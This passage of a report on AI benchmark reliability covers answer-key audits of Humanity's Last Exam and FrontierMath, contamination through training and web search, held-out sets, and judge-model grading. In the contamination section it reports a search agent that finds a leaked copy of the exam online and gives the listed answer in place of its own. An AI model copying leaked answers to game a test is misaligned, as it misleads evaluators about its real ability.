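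FutureHouse and the organisers also disagreed about what counts as evidence. FutureHouse asked whether published research contradicted the answer. The organisers pointed out that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, so reviewers shouldn't look for a paper proving the answer. That is a fair point. They also pointed out that some contributors had based their questions on their own experiments, which a literature search may not find. This is a weaker defence, because if published research contradicts an answer and only a contributor's unpublished result supports it, nobody else can tell whether the contributor found something new or made a mistake.

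None of these figures is strictly an error rate, because an expert can object to a correct answer and several experts can accept a wrong one, particularly if they have read the author's explanation first. Some questions are too vague for any answer to be right. The organisers settled disputes from the student audits by discussing them until they, the auditors and the question authors agreed, and authors have an interest in keeping their questions. FutureHouse also had an interest in its finding, which drew attention to its own research tools. For chemistry and biology, it seems safe to say that between a sixth and a third of the official answers are wrong or seriously open to dispute.

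### HLE-Verified

In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in *HLE-Verified*. Several of them work on the team that builds Alibaba's Qwen language models. They judged each question's wording, official answer and explanation separately, which matters because an explanation can be faulty even when the answer is right.

In the first stage, outside specialists assessed all three parts of each question. Several AI models then attempted each question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the answer key. Alibaba's own reviewers considered both the assessments and the model results, and kept a question unchanged only if they had positive reason to think its wording and answer were sound. The first published version kept 641 questions unchanged.

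The second stage dealt with questions that seemed faulty but repairable. Two outside teams separately proposed corrections to the wording, solution and answer, and models suggested more. Alibaba's reviewers then chose or combined these corrections, producing 1,170 revised questions. Each revised question still had to test what its author had meant to test. The remaining 689 questions went into an "uncertain" group, each with a note on what kind of specialist might resolve it. A later version of the paper moved 27 questions from the revised group to the unchanged one, leaving 668 unchanged, 1,143 revised and 689 uncertain.

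The team counted a question as revised even if it had changed only the explanation, which plays no part in the marking, so the 1,170 revised questions, 47% of the exam, did not necessarily have wrong answers. The published scores allow a better estimate. Seven models gained roughly 8 to 11 points on the whole exam, but 30 to 40 points on the text questions whose wording or answer the team had changed. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, dividing the overall gain by the gain on the changed questions gives the share that had changed. For five of the seven models this comes to 26%. (For the other two, the paper's text and its table give different gains.) So about a quarter of the text questions had a fault that could affect the score. It is a coincidence that the invented example above also has a figure of 26%.

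Even within that quarter, some changes only repaired broken notation or added a missing condition. Of the faulty official answers, about 70% in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine were plainly wrong, and the rest were incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass the first stage, 38% had answers the team judged invalid. If about three-quarters of the questions in that subject did not pass, as in the whole exam, then roughly 28% of all the subject's answers were invalid, close to FutureHouse's 29%. The agreement is encouraging, although Zhai and colleagues knew of the earlier audit when they did their own.

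Some of their corrections are hard to dispute. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves most of the eye's muscles. The original answer for the site of the damage was the reticular formation, a diffuse network running through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve begins. For an algebraic geometry question, the team worked out the first few cases and found that the official formula gave the wrong numbers.

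A correction to a computer science question is less clear-cut. The question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller "draft" model propose text that the main model accepts or rejects. It asks what fraction of proposals are accepted if the same model plays both parts. In theory the answer is 1, because the chance of acceptance depends on the ratio of two probabilities that are now identical. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because the two parts run different routines on the graphics chip and their rounding differs a little. The team changed it to exactly 1. An engineer who had run this test on real hardware could reasonably defend the original answer, so the new one may also be open to dispute.

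The table gives results for five of the models on text-only questions. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming the team had changed 26% of the questions.

| Model | Whole exam, original (%) | Whole exam, corrected (%) | Changed questions, before (%) | Changed questions, after (%) | Unchanged questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 48 |
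| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 | 36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 24 |

The corrections raise every score but leave these five models in the same order. The errors in the original key therefore matter less for identifying the best model than the audits might suggest, but they matter a good deal more for measuring how much of the exam a model can do.

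All five models do better on the repaired questions than on the unchanged ones. The gap is largest for the weakest model, Grok, which gets 43% of the repaired questions right but only about 24% of the others. Many of the repaired questions may simply be easy, since a question with a wrong key can pass the filter without being hard. A more worrying possibility is that the new keys favour answers that models tend to give. Models helped to flag the faulty questions and suggested some of the repairs, so a mistake shared by several models could have ended up in a corrected key. Human specialists could distinguish between the two explanations by solving a sample of the repaired questions without seeing either key.

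Alibaba also competes on this exam, and corrections that raise scores make its models look more capable. But its own Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained about 8 or 9 points, in line with its rivals' gains, so there is no sign that the team favoured it. The team has also published the data, so anyone can check individual corrections.

The audit is much less informative about the humanities. The specialists were trained in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and the team attempted repairs mainly in those fields. Around three-quarters of the humanities and social science questions that did not pass the first stage still had uncertain answers, much as in engineering. The 1,811 questions that the team kept or repaired therefore lean even more towards science than the original exam.

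### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath turned out to have more faults than anyone had estimated for HLE's chemistry questions, even though mathematics should be the easiest subject to check. A mathematical answer follows from the wording of the question, and no later experiment can overturn it.

Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before the release. Epoch AI then arranged a second review of a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20, a rate it described as comparable to that of other major benchmarks. Epoch AI later wrote in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but assumed 10% to be on the safe side. With that assumption, it estimated that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach of current models. Some of those problems may have looked out of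 reach because their official answers were wrong.

On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of these flags were valid and began a full human review. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the outcome, published on 12 June. The new version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, leaving 338. Problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, were removed at a higher rate, with 7 of 50 dropped compared with 5 of the other 300.

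The 42% can't be treated as a rate of wrong answers, because some corrections may have dealt with smaller faults. The AI-assisted review had flagged a smaller share, a third, as fatally flawed, but even that is more than six times what the second human review had found. A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers who read a worked solution tend to follow its reasoning, including a plausible wrong step, while a solver who starts from the problem alone isn't influenced by it. By 2026 the leading models could solve many of these problems from scratch, which gave Epoch AI a cheap independent attempt at each one. In 2024 it would have had to pay a specialist for hours or days of work on each attempt.

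This should lower confidence in HLE's 15.4% as well, because a low error count from human review is reliable only if the reviewers were likely to spot errors. HLE was written largely by researchers but audited by students, who were probably less qualified for their task than the mathematicians who checked FrontierMath. This doesn't mean HLE's true rate is 42%, since the two exams have different authors, formats and subjects.

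### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The argument over HLE's chemistry answers led the organisers to plan HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version. The original 2,500 questions stay fixed, mistakes included, so researchers can still compare new scores with old ones. A score on HLE-Rolling means little without the version's date, because a model may gain two points from a round of corrections. Corrections also depend on somebody reporting the error, as in the bug bounty, unless the organisers pay specialists to check questions that nobody has reported.

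HLE-Diamond also comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted it in October in place of the original exam, but did not explain in the announcement how the organisers had chosen the 1,000 questions, who had checked the answers or how many keys had changed. Dropping questions that strong models failed would have removed many wrong keys, along with some of the best hard questions. Dropping questions that strong models passed would have raised the share of wrong keys, as in the invented example.

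The models' scores put a rough upper limit on the share of official answers that are wrong. Two leading models score 78% on the reasoning half, so at most 22% of its official answers can be wrong, unless the models are reproducing wrong answers. The limit is looser for the knowledge half, at 42%, because the best score there is 58%. FutureHouse also found the most fault with knowledge questions, so an independent audit should start with them.

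### The score ceiling

The audits can be used to estimate HLE's noise ceiling, the score a perfect solver would get. If 18% of the official answers are wrong, that ceiling is about 82%. A solver who gets 80% of the questions with correct official answers right will score about 66% (0.82 × 0.80), which is 14 points below the solver's accuracy on those questions.

Dividing the score by the share of sound questions reverses the calculation. The table does this for a reported score of 50% and shows how much the result depends on which audit is used. FutureHouse's figure applies only to chemistry and biology, so the last row is a pessimistic case for the exam as a whole.

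| Share of wrong keys | Perfect solver scores | Solver right on 80% of sound questions scores | True accuracy behind a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | 84.6% | 67.7% | 59% |
| 18% | 82% | 65.6% | 61% |
| 29% | 71% | 56.8% | 70% |

The calculation assumes that a solver never matches a wrong key. Real models sometimes do, because they share a common misconception with the question's author or pick the same wrong option by luck. In the HLE-Verified results, models scored between 8% and 20% on the faulty questions before the team repaired them, though some of those faults were minor and left a correct answer recognisable. If 18% of keys are wrong and a model matches 10% of them, its score rises by 1.8 points, so the correction in the last column would be slightly too large. The judge models that decide whether a response matches the key also make mistakes, which can move the ceiling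 further.

The simplest explanation for a score well above the ceiling would be that the model had seen the answer key. If 18% of an exam's official answers were wrong, a model could score 95% only by giving most of those same wrong answers.

Wrong answer keys also distort calibration error, the gap between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. If a model solves a question correctly and says it is 95% sure, a wrong key makes it look badly overconfident. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 points with the original versions to 28 with the corrected ones. Some of the overconfidence measured on HLE therefore comes from errors in the exam.

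### How to check an answer key

The audits suggest that organisers should filter the questions first and then check those that remain, since there are fewer of them and a larger share of their official answers are wrong. In the invented example, a thorough check would find wrong official answers for one in four of the 1,915 remaining questions, compared with one in twenty of all 10,000 submissions.

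Two specialists should then solve each surviving question without seeing the official answer or its explanation. At a rough guess of two hours per attempt and $100 an hour, two attempts at each of 2,500 questions would cost $1 million, twice HLE's prize pool. Organisers who can't afford that could write a smaller exam. A thousand questions with reliable answers would be more informative than 2,500 with several hundred doubtful answers, especially once models' scores approach the ceiling.

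Strong models should also attempt every question, preferably models from several developers that were not used in the filtering. When the models agree on an answer that differs from the key, a specialist should recheck the question. FrontierMath shows how many errors this can uncover after human review has missed them. But the models should only flag questions for review. If they also settle the answers, the exam will gradually come to reward the answers models already give, which remains an unresolved concern about HLE-Verified. Specialists should also check some questions on which the models and the key agree, because a misconception shared by both would not be flagged.

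A single objection, from a person or a model, should be enough to reopen a question but not to change its answer. The question's author should then supply a derivation, a published source or the experimental data, and a specialist with no stake in the question should decide. If the author relies on unpublished results, they should show them to the specialist in confidence. If the evidence doesn't settle the dispute, the organizers should remove the question from the scored exam until it does, and say publicly that it is in dispute without hinting at the answer.

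After the repairs, the organisers still need to measure how many errors remain. Specialists who have not worked on the exam should solve a random sample of the finished questions without seeing the official answers. A sample of 400 would estimate an error rate of around 18% to within about four percentage points. The organisers should publish the error rate for each subject, which requires larger samples in small fields such as engineering. They should also recalculate earlier models' scores whenever they change an official answer.

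## Keeping the questions and answers out of training data and web search

Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or answers, either in training or through web search during the test. It gives a model credit for expertise it may not have, even when the answer key has been corrected. HLE's organisers put 2,500 questions and their answers online so that anyone could run the exam, and developers gather training text from the internet. Many models can also search the web while they answer.

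### Four ways for a question to leak

The most obvious leak is a copy of the question and its answer in the training text. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the effect of training a small Qwen model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of every question in six benchmarks. The model averaged 53% on those benchmarks, compared with 42% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. Training on 1.2 million ordinary examples gave 61%, so fewer than 4,000 copied examples produced more than half the gain of the much larger training set. The contaminated model still missed almost half of the questions, so a middling score doesn't prove that an exam hasn't leaked.

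A model that has memorised a question usually does worse when somebody rewords it, changes its numbers or replaces it with a new question of the same difficulty. Mistakes in HLE's answer key allow another check, because a model that has memorised the key should give the wrong answers as readily as the right ones. In Alibaba's audit, leading models matched the original key much less often on the questions the team later repaired than on the others, so they had probably not memorised the whole key, although they could have memorised parts of it.

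Published discussion of a question is harder to trace in training data than a copy of the question. For example, FutureHouse's criticism of the noble-gas question gave the official answer, oganesson, so a model trained on that page could learn the answer without seeing the HLE files. Developers can search their training text for the exact wording of test questions, but this misses a blog post that explains the same point in other words. Testing the model with a reworded question doesn't expose the leak either, because the model has learned the fact, not the wording. The remaining sign is that the model scores higher on the discussed questions than on equally hard ones that nobody has discussed.

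Forecasting tests show how much a model can gain from reading about the answer during training. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that models' accuracy was up to 26 percentage points higher on events settled before their training data ended. On events settled later, the gap between the large commercial models and those that researchers ran on their own computers shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%. This is an extreme case, because newspapers report the outcomes of events but rarely print the answers to expert-level exam questions. The study also found that unusual confidence is an unreliable sign of contamination. Google's Gemini models gave more extreme probabilities for events settled before their training data ended, while Anthropic's models gained about as much accuracy on such events without becoming more extreme.

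Developers can also train a model on thousands of new questions written to resemble the exam. This may teach it real mathematics or chemistry, but it may also teach it patterns specific to the exam. For example, HLE's filter favoured questions in which the obvious answer is wrong, so a model could gain marks by learning to avoid the obvious answer. Private questions from the same exam would not reveal this, because the same strategy would work on them. A rise in scores on one benchmark but not on other tests of the same subject would suggest the problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a check of this kind, comparing benchmarks to see whether scores on one became inflated after its release. The check cannot distinguish leaked questions from training aimed at the task.

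Finally, a model with web access may find the answer during the test and copy it. This leaves the clearest evidence, because the evaluator can record every page the model opens. In one log from a Scale AI study, a search agent (a model that plans and runs its own searches) worked out an answer, then found a copy of HLE online that listed a different one, and gave the listed answer instead.

### Canary strings and blocked websites

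A canary string is a unique run of characters that an exam's makers put in its files. Developers can search their training text for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a finished model can recite the string, it has almost certainly trained on such a document. The method takes very little effort, but it relies on developers to delete the documents and on everyone who copies the exam to keep the string. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), the Scale AI study, reports that other people had posted copies of HLE and GPQA with the strings removed.

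Those copies were on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets. The official versions of both exams are gated there, meaning that users have to request access. Gating keeps out simple web crawlers and is a small inconvenience to researchers, but anyone who gets access can repost the files without a gate. Han and colleagues asked for several such copies of HLE to be taken down or gated.

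An evaluator can also stop a search agent from opening particular websites. Blocking Hugging Face removes little useful information, since a chemist would seldom look there for a reaction. Blocking every page published after the exam came out is more thorough, but it also removes new research that an expert might legitimately use, and it fails when a page has no reliable date. Blocking every site that might discuss a question would exclude many journals.

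Han and colleagues therefore recommend combining several imperfect safeguards, including website filters, searches of the retrieved text for the exact question, and log reviews by people or models. They published their own logs so that others could check them, but warn that published logs can spread the questions further, so evaluators who publish theirs should remove the questions and answers first.

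### How HLE's organisers removed searchable questions

Before finalising HLE's public set in April 2025, Phan and colleagues looked for questions that a web search could answer. They flagged a question if a model with search tools got it right and the same model without them got it wrong. For this they used search versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Perplexity's Sonar models. People then checked each flagged question and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Phan and colleagues report that leading models scored about the same before and after the removals.

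The human check was necessary because lucky guesses alone produce many flags. A model that guesses among five options both times will be wrong without search and right with it 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), so the automatic step would flag about one in six of the questions where search didn't help. Removing all of these would throw away good questions. The procedure can also miss searchable questions, because a weak search model may fail to find a page that a better one would find.

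The organisers told reviewers that a question was fine if its answer appeared in a research paper, journal or book. Later results suggest that online research helped a great deal. Han and colleagues tested Perplexity's agents on the final 2,500 questions in May and June 2025, and search roughly tripled the HLE score of the strongest agent, Sonar Deep Research. Even when limited to pages dated before HLE's release, the agents did much better than they did without search.

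Repeating the audit with the search agents of late 2026 would catch more questions, but it might remove too many. A strong agent can find a large share of all written facts, so the audit would gradually remove questions about documented knowledge and leave mostly reasoning problems and unpublished results. Organisers who want to test knowledge would do better to keep the knowledge questions and run the exam without search.

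### How much copied answers add to a score

Han and colleagues gave all of HLE to three of Perplexity's search agents and recorded the address of every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if an address belonged to Hugging Face and contained the letters "hle". With Sonar Pro, 84 of 2,500 questions (about 3.4%) were contaminated, and the share was about the same with each of the other two agents. Accuracy was higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, by more than 10 points for Sonar Pro and more than 20 points for Sonar Deep Research.

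Those gaps could have arisen because the contaminated questions were easier. To rule this out, the researchers reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. A 15-point gain on 3.4% of the questions adds about half a point to the overall score. This is enough to reverse the ranking of two nearly tied models, but it is far smaller than the total gain from search.

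Half a point is probably too low an estimate, because the check covered only one website. When the researchers limited the agents to pages published before HLE came out, scores were lower than with unrestricted search, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research. Some of the later pages may have contained copies or discussions of the questions. But others may have been legitimate newer sources, and the date filter may also have excluded older pages with missing dates, so the lower scores aren't a clean measure of leakage. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

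A web address is weak evidence of contamination, since a page about a dataset need not contain the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined what the agents had read and distinguished between search results that pointed to a benchmark or exam site, pages that contained the question or its source passage, and pages that contained the question and its answer. They used a language model to judge whether a page revealed the answer. Compared with human labels on one benchmark, the model had no false positives and detected 83% of the real cases.

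The researchers ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on 149 medical questions from HLE. Its search results included suspicious sites for 72 of them, but it found an explicit answer for only 3. It got all 3 right, so copied answers could have added at most 2 points to its score of 24.8%. The researchers estimate the inflation on HLE at up to 4%, which matches the difference between that score and its 20.8% on questions with no suspicious results. But the two scores cover different sets of questions, and with only 149 questions in total, the difference could easily be due to chance.

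Older exams leaked far more. Tongyi found explicit answers for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set based on medical entrance exams that revision websites have copied for years. The choice of agent also mattered. On MedQA, another medical benchmark, Tongyi found the answers to 34 of 1,273 questions, or under 3%, while Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions. The three leaks found in 149 HLE questions may therefore reflect how well Tongyi searches as much as how many HLE answers are online. Both the number of copies online and agents' skill at finding them are likely to increase.

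Copied answers cannot explain most of what models gain from web access. Wang and colleagues note that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on HLE without the web and 38.6% with it. Most of that 13-point gain probably comes from ordinary research, which is a useful ability but different from answering unaided, so evaluators should report the two kinds of run separately.

### What HLE's private questions can detect

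Outsiders can inspect the log of a model's web searches, but only the developer has access to its training data. Organisers therefore usually keep some questions private, as a held-out set. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, some of the public ones were probably in its training data.

HLE has two such sets. The organisers kept back some of the original questions, and Phan and colleagues describe a second private set chosen from thousands of late submissions. Scale AI called the original reserve "a small subset" and gave no number. In August 2025, Scale AI said on its leaderboard page for the exam that it was not reporting scores on the private questions. A newer version of the page from Scale Labs still describes them as a periodic check on overfitting, meaning better performance on the public questions than on others like them. Without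 published results, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has found a problem. The private reserve is also shrinking, because some of its questions were moved into the version of the exam announced in September 2026.

Suppose there are 500 private questions and a model gets about half of each set right. The standard error of a score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. For the difference between two scores, the quantities under the root are added:

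√(0.25/2,500 + 0.25/500) = 0.0245, or 2.45 points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.8 points. If the model scored 52% on the public questions and 48% on the private ones, that 4-point gap could be due to chance. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of private set. Its last column shows how many public answers a model could have memorised before the expected gap reached the margin. Since the model would have got half of those questions right anyway, every two memorised answers add only one mark on average.

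| Private questions | 95% margin on the gap (points) | Public answers memorised to produce that gap |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6.5 | 325 |
| 500 | 4.8 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 183 |
| 2,500 | 2.8 | 139 |

With 500 private questions, a model could have memorized 240 public answers and still have only a 50% chance of showing a suspicious gap. The comparison would miss a half-point gain from copied answers, as in the Hugging Face test. Adding private questions helps less and less, because the 2,500 public questions also have sampling error. Even with unlimited private questions, the margin would be about two points, so this comparison can never reliably detect a gap that small.

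Organisers can learn more from the same questions by comparing several models. If the private questions happen to be harder, every model's score will drop, so a model whose score drops much further than the others' is suspect. Models also tend to get the same questions right, so comparing them cancels some of the chance variation. With a correlation of 0.7 between two models' results, the margin of error on the difference between their public-private gaps is about 3.7 points, compared with 4.8 for one model's gap alone. Models trained before January 2025 are the best comparison because they cannot have seen the published exam.

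*GIM* (2026) made this comparison for a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills. It estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately from the public and the private questions. The two estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did unusually well on the public set. But the benchmark was new, so models had had little opportunity to train on its public questions. The result mainly confirms that the two sets are well matched, so it is a good baseline for repeating the comparison a year later. HLE's organisers could publish a similar baseline from the models they tested in 2025.

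HLE's private questions are meant to match the public ones, so they are suited to detecting memorised answers but not training aimed at the exam's style. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) makes this drawback of matched sets explicit by simulating developers competing on benchmarks. In the simulation, private questions test a different mix of skills from public ones, and the size of the difference determines how well developers can prepare. If the mix is identical, keeping questions private changes only the noise in the scores and the delay in reporting them.

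### Replacing the questions

Organisers can also accept that public questions will leak and keep writing new ones. *LiveClin* (2026), a medical benchmark built from published case reports, has a new public release twice a year. Its makers also run a smaller private test every month to catch contamination early, using three cases from each of 72 disease groups. Clinicians check every case in both, so the benchmark needs their time for as long as it runs. Scores from different releases are also hard to compare unless the organisers retest older models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* estimates that a typical developer improves its best score on a benchmark about every three months, so roughly two rounds of new models would be tested on each six-month release.

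The most secure questions are those that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI runs a test made of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. By late October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. Every solution appeared after the training cutoffs of all the tested models, so no model could have learned one in training. A problem loses this protection once somebody publishes a solution, and the format works only where a proof can be checked without an answer key, which rules out the Hebrew syllable question.

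### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Private questions protect an exam only if the people who hold them can be trusted, and this became a problem for FrontierMath. The mathematicians who wrote its unpublished problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems by email or put them in online editors. Many of them did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% in a test OpenAI ran itself.

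In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wider attention to the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems. One reader told him to get that in writing. A contributor to the benchmark answered that a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring either, since outsiders couldn't check it and developers sometimes train on test data without noticing.

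Other readers pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. A developer that holds the test can run it on many experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. The final model would then score higher on FrontierMath than its general ability in mathematics warranted, even if everyone had kept the promise. Rival developers did not have this access, so the arrangement also made comparisons between companies less fair.

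Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any model on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI was also finishing a held-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, and it promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started work. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's result. But according to The Decoder, he also said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

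The 50 held-out problems could reveal wholesale memorisation, but not the smaller advantage of having tuned a model against the test. With accuracy near 25%, the 95% margin on the difference between those problems and the other 250 is about 13 points, so OpenAI's model could have scored 25% on the problems it might have seen and 13% on the rest without clear evidence of a leak. Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI broke its promise, but the public had to rely on that promise when the first impressive score came out.

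Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Twelve of the 338 problems are now public, and published scores normally come from the rest. Besides reducing trust, secrecy delayed corrections. Outsiders could report wrong answers in HLE within weeks, whereas FrontierMath's faults went uncorrected for 19 months.

### Between openness and secrecy

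*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists several options between publishing an entire exam and keeping it all private, such as publishing the questions without the answers or giving the full set only to academic researchers. Publishing only the questions lets specialists object to bad wording and solve the problems themselves, but developers can also solve them and train on their solutions. Giving researchers access allows outside checks, but each additional reader could leak the material. Even if the exam is fully private, organisers have to send the questions to the developer's computers to test a commercial model, so they need an agreement that the developer will not keep them.

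A good compromise for an exam like HLE would be to score models on private questions and publish each batch when it is retired. Outsiders could then look for errors in the old batch, and the organisers could correct the scores for any they find. Before the first test, the organisers could publish a cryptographic hash of the private questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders could later check the published questions against the hash to confirm that nobody had changed them after seeing the results.

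Evaluators have recently begun keeping more of their tests private. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of private, held-out test sets in its Intelligence Index from 20% to 40%, saying that this made the index harder for developers to game. In October, it raised the share based on private test sets or held-out answers to 60%. It also removed the published questions from its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, and released a separate public sample on which models score about the same as on the private questions. The sample shows readers what the test is like without weakening it.

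HLE-Diamond has a 10% weight in the October index but is apparently not part of the private share. The four tests that the firm has described as private or as having held-out answers already make up 55%, so adding HLE-Diamond would make it 65%. A developer could therefore still raise its position by training on HLE-Diamond's published questions, although a ten-point gain on that test would add only one point to the index.

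## Grading the answers

Grading an answer can be as simple as checking a letter or a short phrase, or it can take a group of specialists several days. The grading method also limits the kinds of questions an exam can include, which is why HLE excluded proofs and essays.

### Multiple choice and exact match

A program marks a multiple-choice question by comparing the letter the model picked with the letter in the answer key, which doesn't show how the model reached its answer. A model can pick the right option by guessing, but also after making a mistake in its reasoning. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes how older models made small calculation errors and still chose the right option because their result was close to it. Without the options, they would have given the wrong number.

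The simplest way to mark a short answer is exact match, in which a program checks whether the response is identical to the official answer, character for character. This works for a whole number or a chess move, but it fails when a correct answer can take several forms. If the official answer is "0.5", the program rejects "1/2". Counting shared words allows some variation in wording but has the same weakness. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which mean the same thing in context but score 0% because they share no words.

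### HLE's judge model

HLE avoids the rigidity of exact match by using a language model as a judge to mark the responses. Phan and colleagues ask every model taking HLE to reply in three labelled parts: an explanation, an answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, then receives the question, the whole response and the official answer. It copies out the final answer from the response, or writes "None" if there isn't one, explains whether that answer matches the official one, and gives a verdict of yes or no. It also records the stated confidence.

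Under its instructions, the judge must look only for meaningful differences between the model's answer and the official one, without commenting on the background, trying to solve the problem or arguing for a different answer. A number within a small margin of error counts as a match, while any ambiguity or inconsistency counts as a failure. These rules stop the judge from overruling a specialist with its own opinion, which would be a serious risk on questions that most models get wrong. But if the official answer is wrong, the judge still applies it just as strictly.

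Phan and colleagues illustrate the comparison with two expressions that look quite different. The official answer is

cos(π/n) / [2(1 + cos(π/n))]

and the model's answer is

cot(π/n) / [2 cot(π/2n)].

The judge starts from the half-angle identity tan(π/2n) = sin(π/n) / (1 + cos(π/n)). Inverting this gives cot(π/2n) = (1 + cos(π/n)) / sin(π/n). Since cot(π/n) is cos(π/n) / sin(π/n), the sines cancel in the division and leave the official answer. A check with n = 3 gives 1/6 for both expressions. Exact-match grading would have marked this response wrong. The judge needed some trigonometry to accept it, but far less than solving the original problem requires.

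The phrase "small margin of error" is vague, since a margin that suits a measured temperature makes no sense for the number of tendons in a hummingbird's tail. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reproduces more specific grading instructions for FrontierScience, a set of science olympiad problems. Under these instructions, the judge should accept rounding to one decimal place (6.69 counts as 6.7), equivalent algebra, other names for the same compound, and answers that agree once the judge allows for units.

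### How often judge models make mistakes

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) measured judge error on HLE's short-answer questions, using a DeepSeek model as the judge. One researcher marked 127 responses by hand and set aside three as too ambiguous. The judge agreed with the researcher on 120 of the other 124, or 96.8%. It also correctly labelled 195 of 200 artificial test cases, half of which matched the official answer. An error rate of about 3% is low, but with only 124 responses, the true rate could be between about 1% and 8%.

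Agreement was lower in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), where GPT-4o marked long, conversational responses. It agreed with one human marker on 90.2% of 235 responses and with another on 86.0%. The two human markers must therefore have disagreed with each other on at least 4% of the responses, so errors by GPT-4o can't explain all of the disagreement.

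The effect of judge error depends on the score. The table uses a hypothetical judge that fails 3% of right answers and passes 3% of wrong ones.

| True accuracy | Recorded score |
|---|---|
| 3% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 21.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 78.2% |
| 95% | 92.3% |

A weak model gains because it gives many wrong answers that the judge might pass, and a strong model loses because it gives many right answers that the judge might reject. At HLE's launch, this judge would have roughly doubled the lowest scores. The real judge must have been stricter, passing fewer than 3% of wrong answers, because GPT-4o's total recorded score was only 2.7%.

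In the table's example, one model's ten-point lead over another shrinks only to 9.4 points. Comparisons are therefore less sensitive to the judge than the scores themselves, provided the same judge marks both models equally well. For example, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, estimated that a red herring in the question reduced accuracy by 15.0 points with Grok 4.3 as judge and 15.2 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither judge was among the models taking the exam.

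Using different judges to grade different models is riskier. In preliminary tests for *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, a small Qwen judge and a much larger one differed by 1.4% on average, usually because the small one rejected unusual wordings of a right answer. A difference of that size could reverse the order of two closely ranked models. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* uses each model as its own judge and acknowledges that a stronger outside grader could change the accuracies. Evaluators should report the exact version of the judge next to every score and have a person check a few hundred of its verdicts.

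HLE's organisers used GPT-4o to mark the models' attempts while contributors were submitting questions, and o3-mini to mark the finished exam. If GPT-4o marked a right answer wrong, an easy question could get into the exam because it looked too hard for the models. The organisers knew that GPT-4o sometimes made this mistake and told reviewers to look for such cases. For HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis uses a language model that it calls an equality checker.

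### Right answers with faulty reasoning

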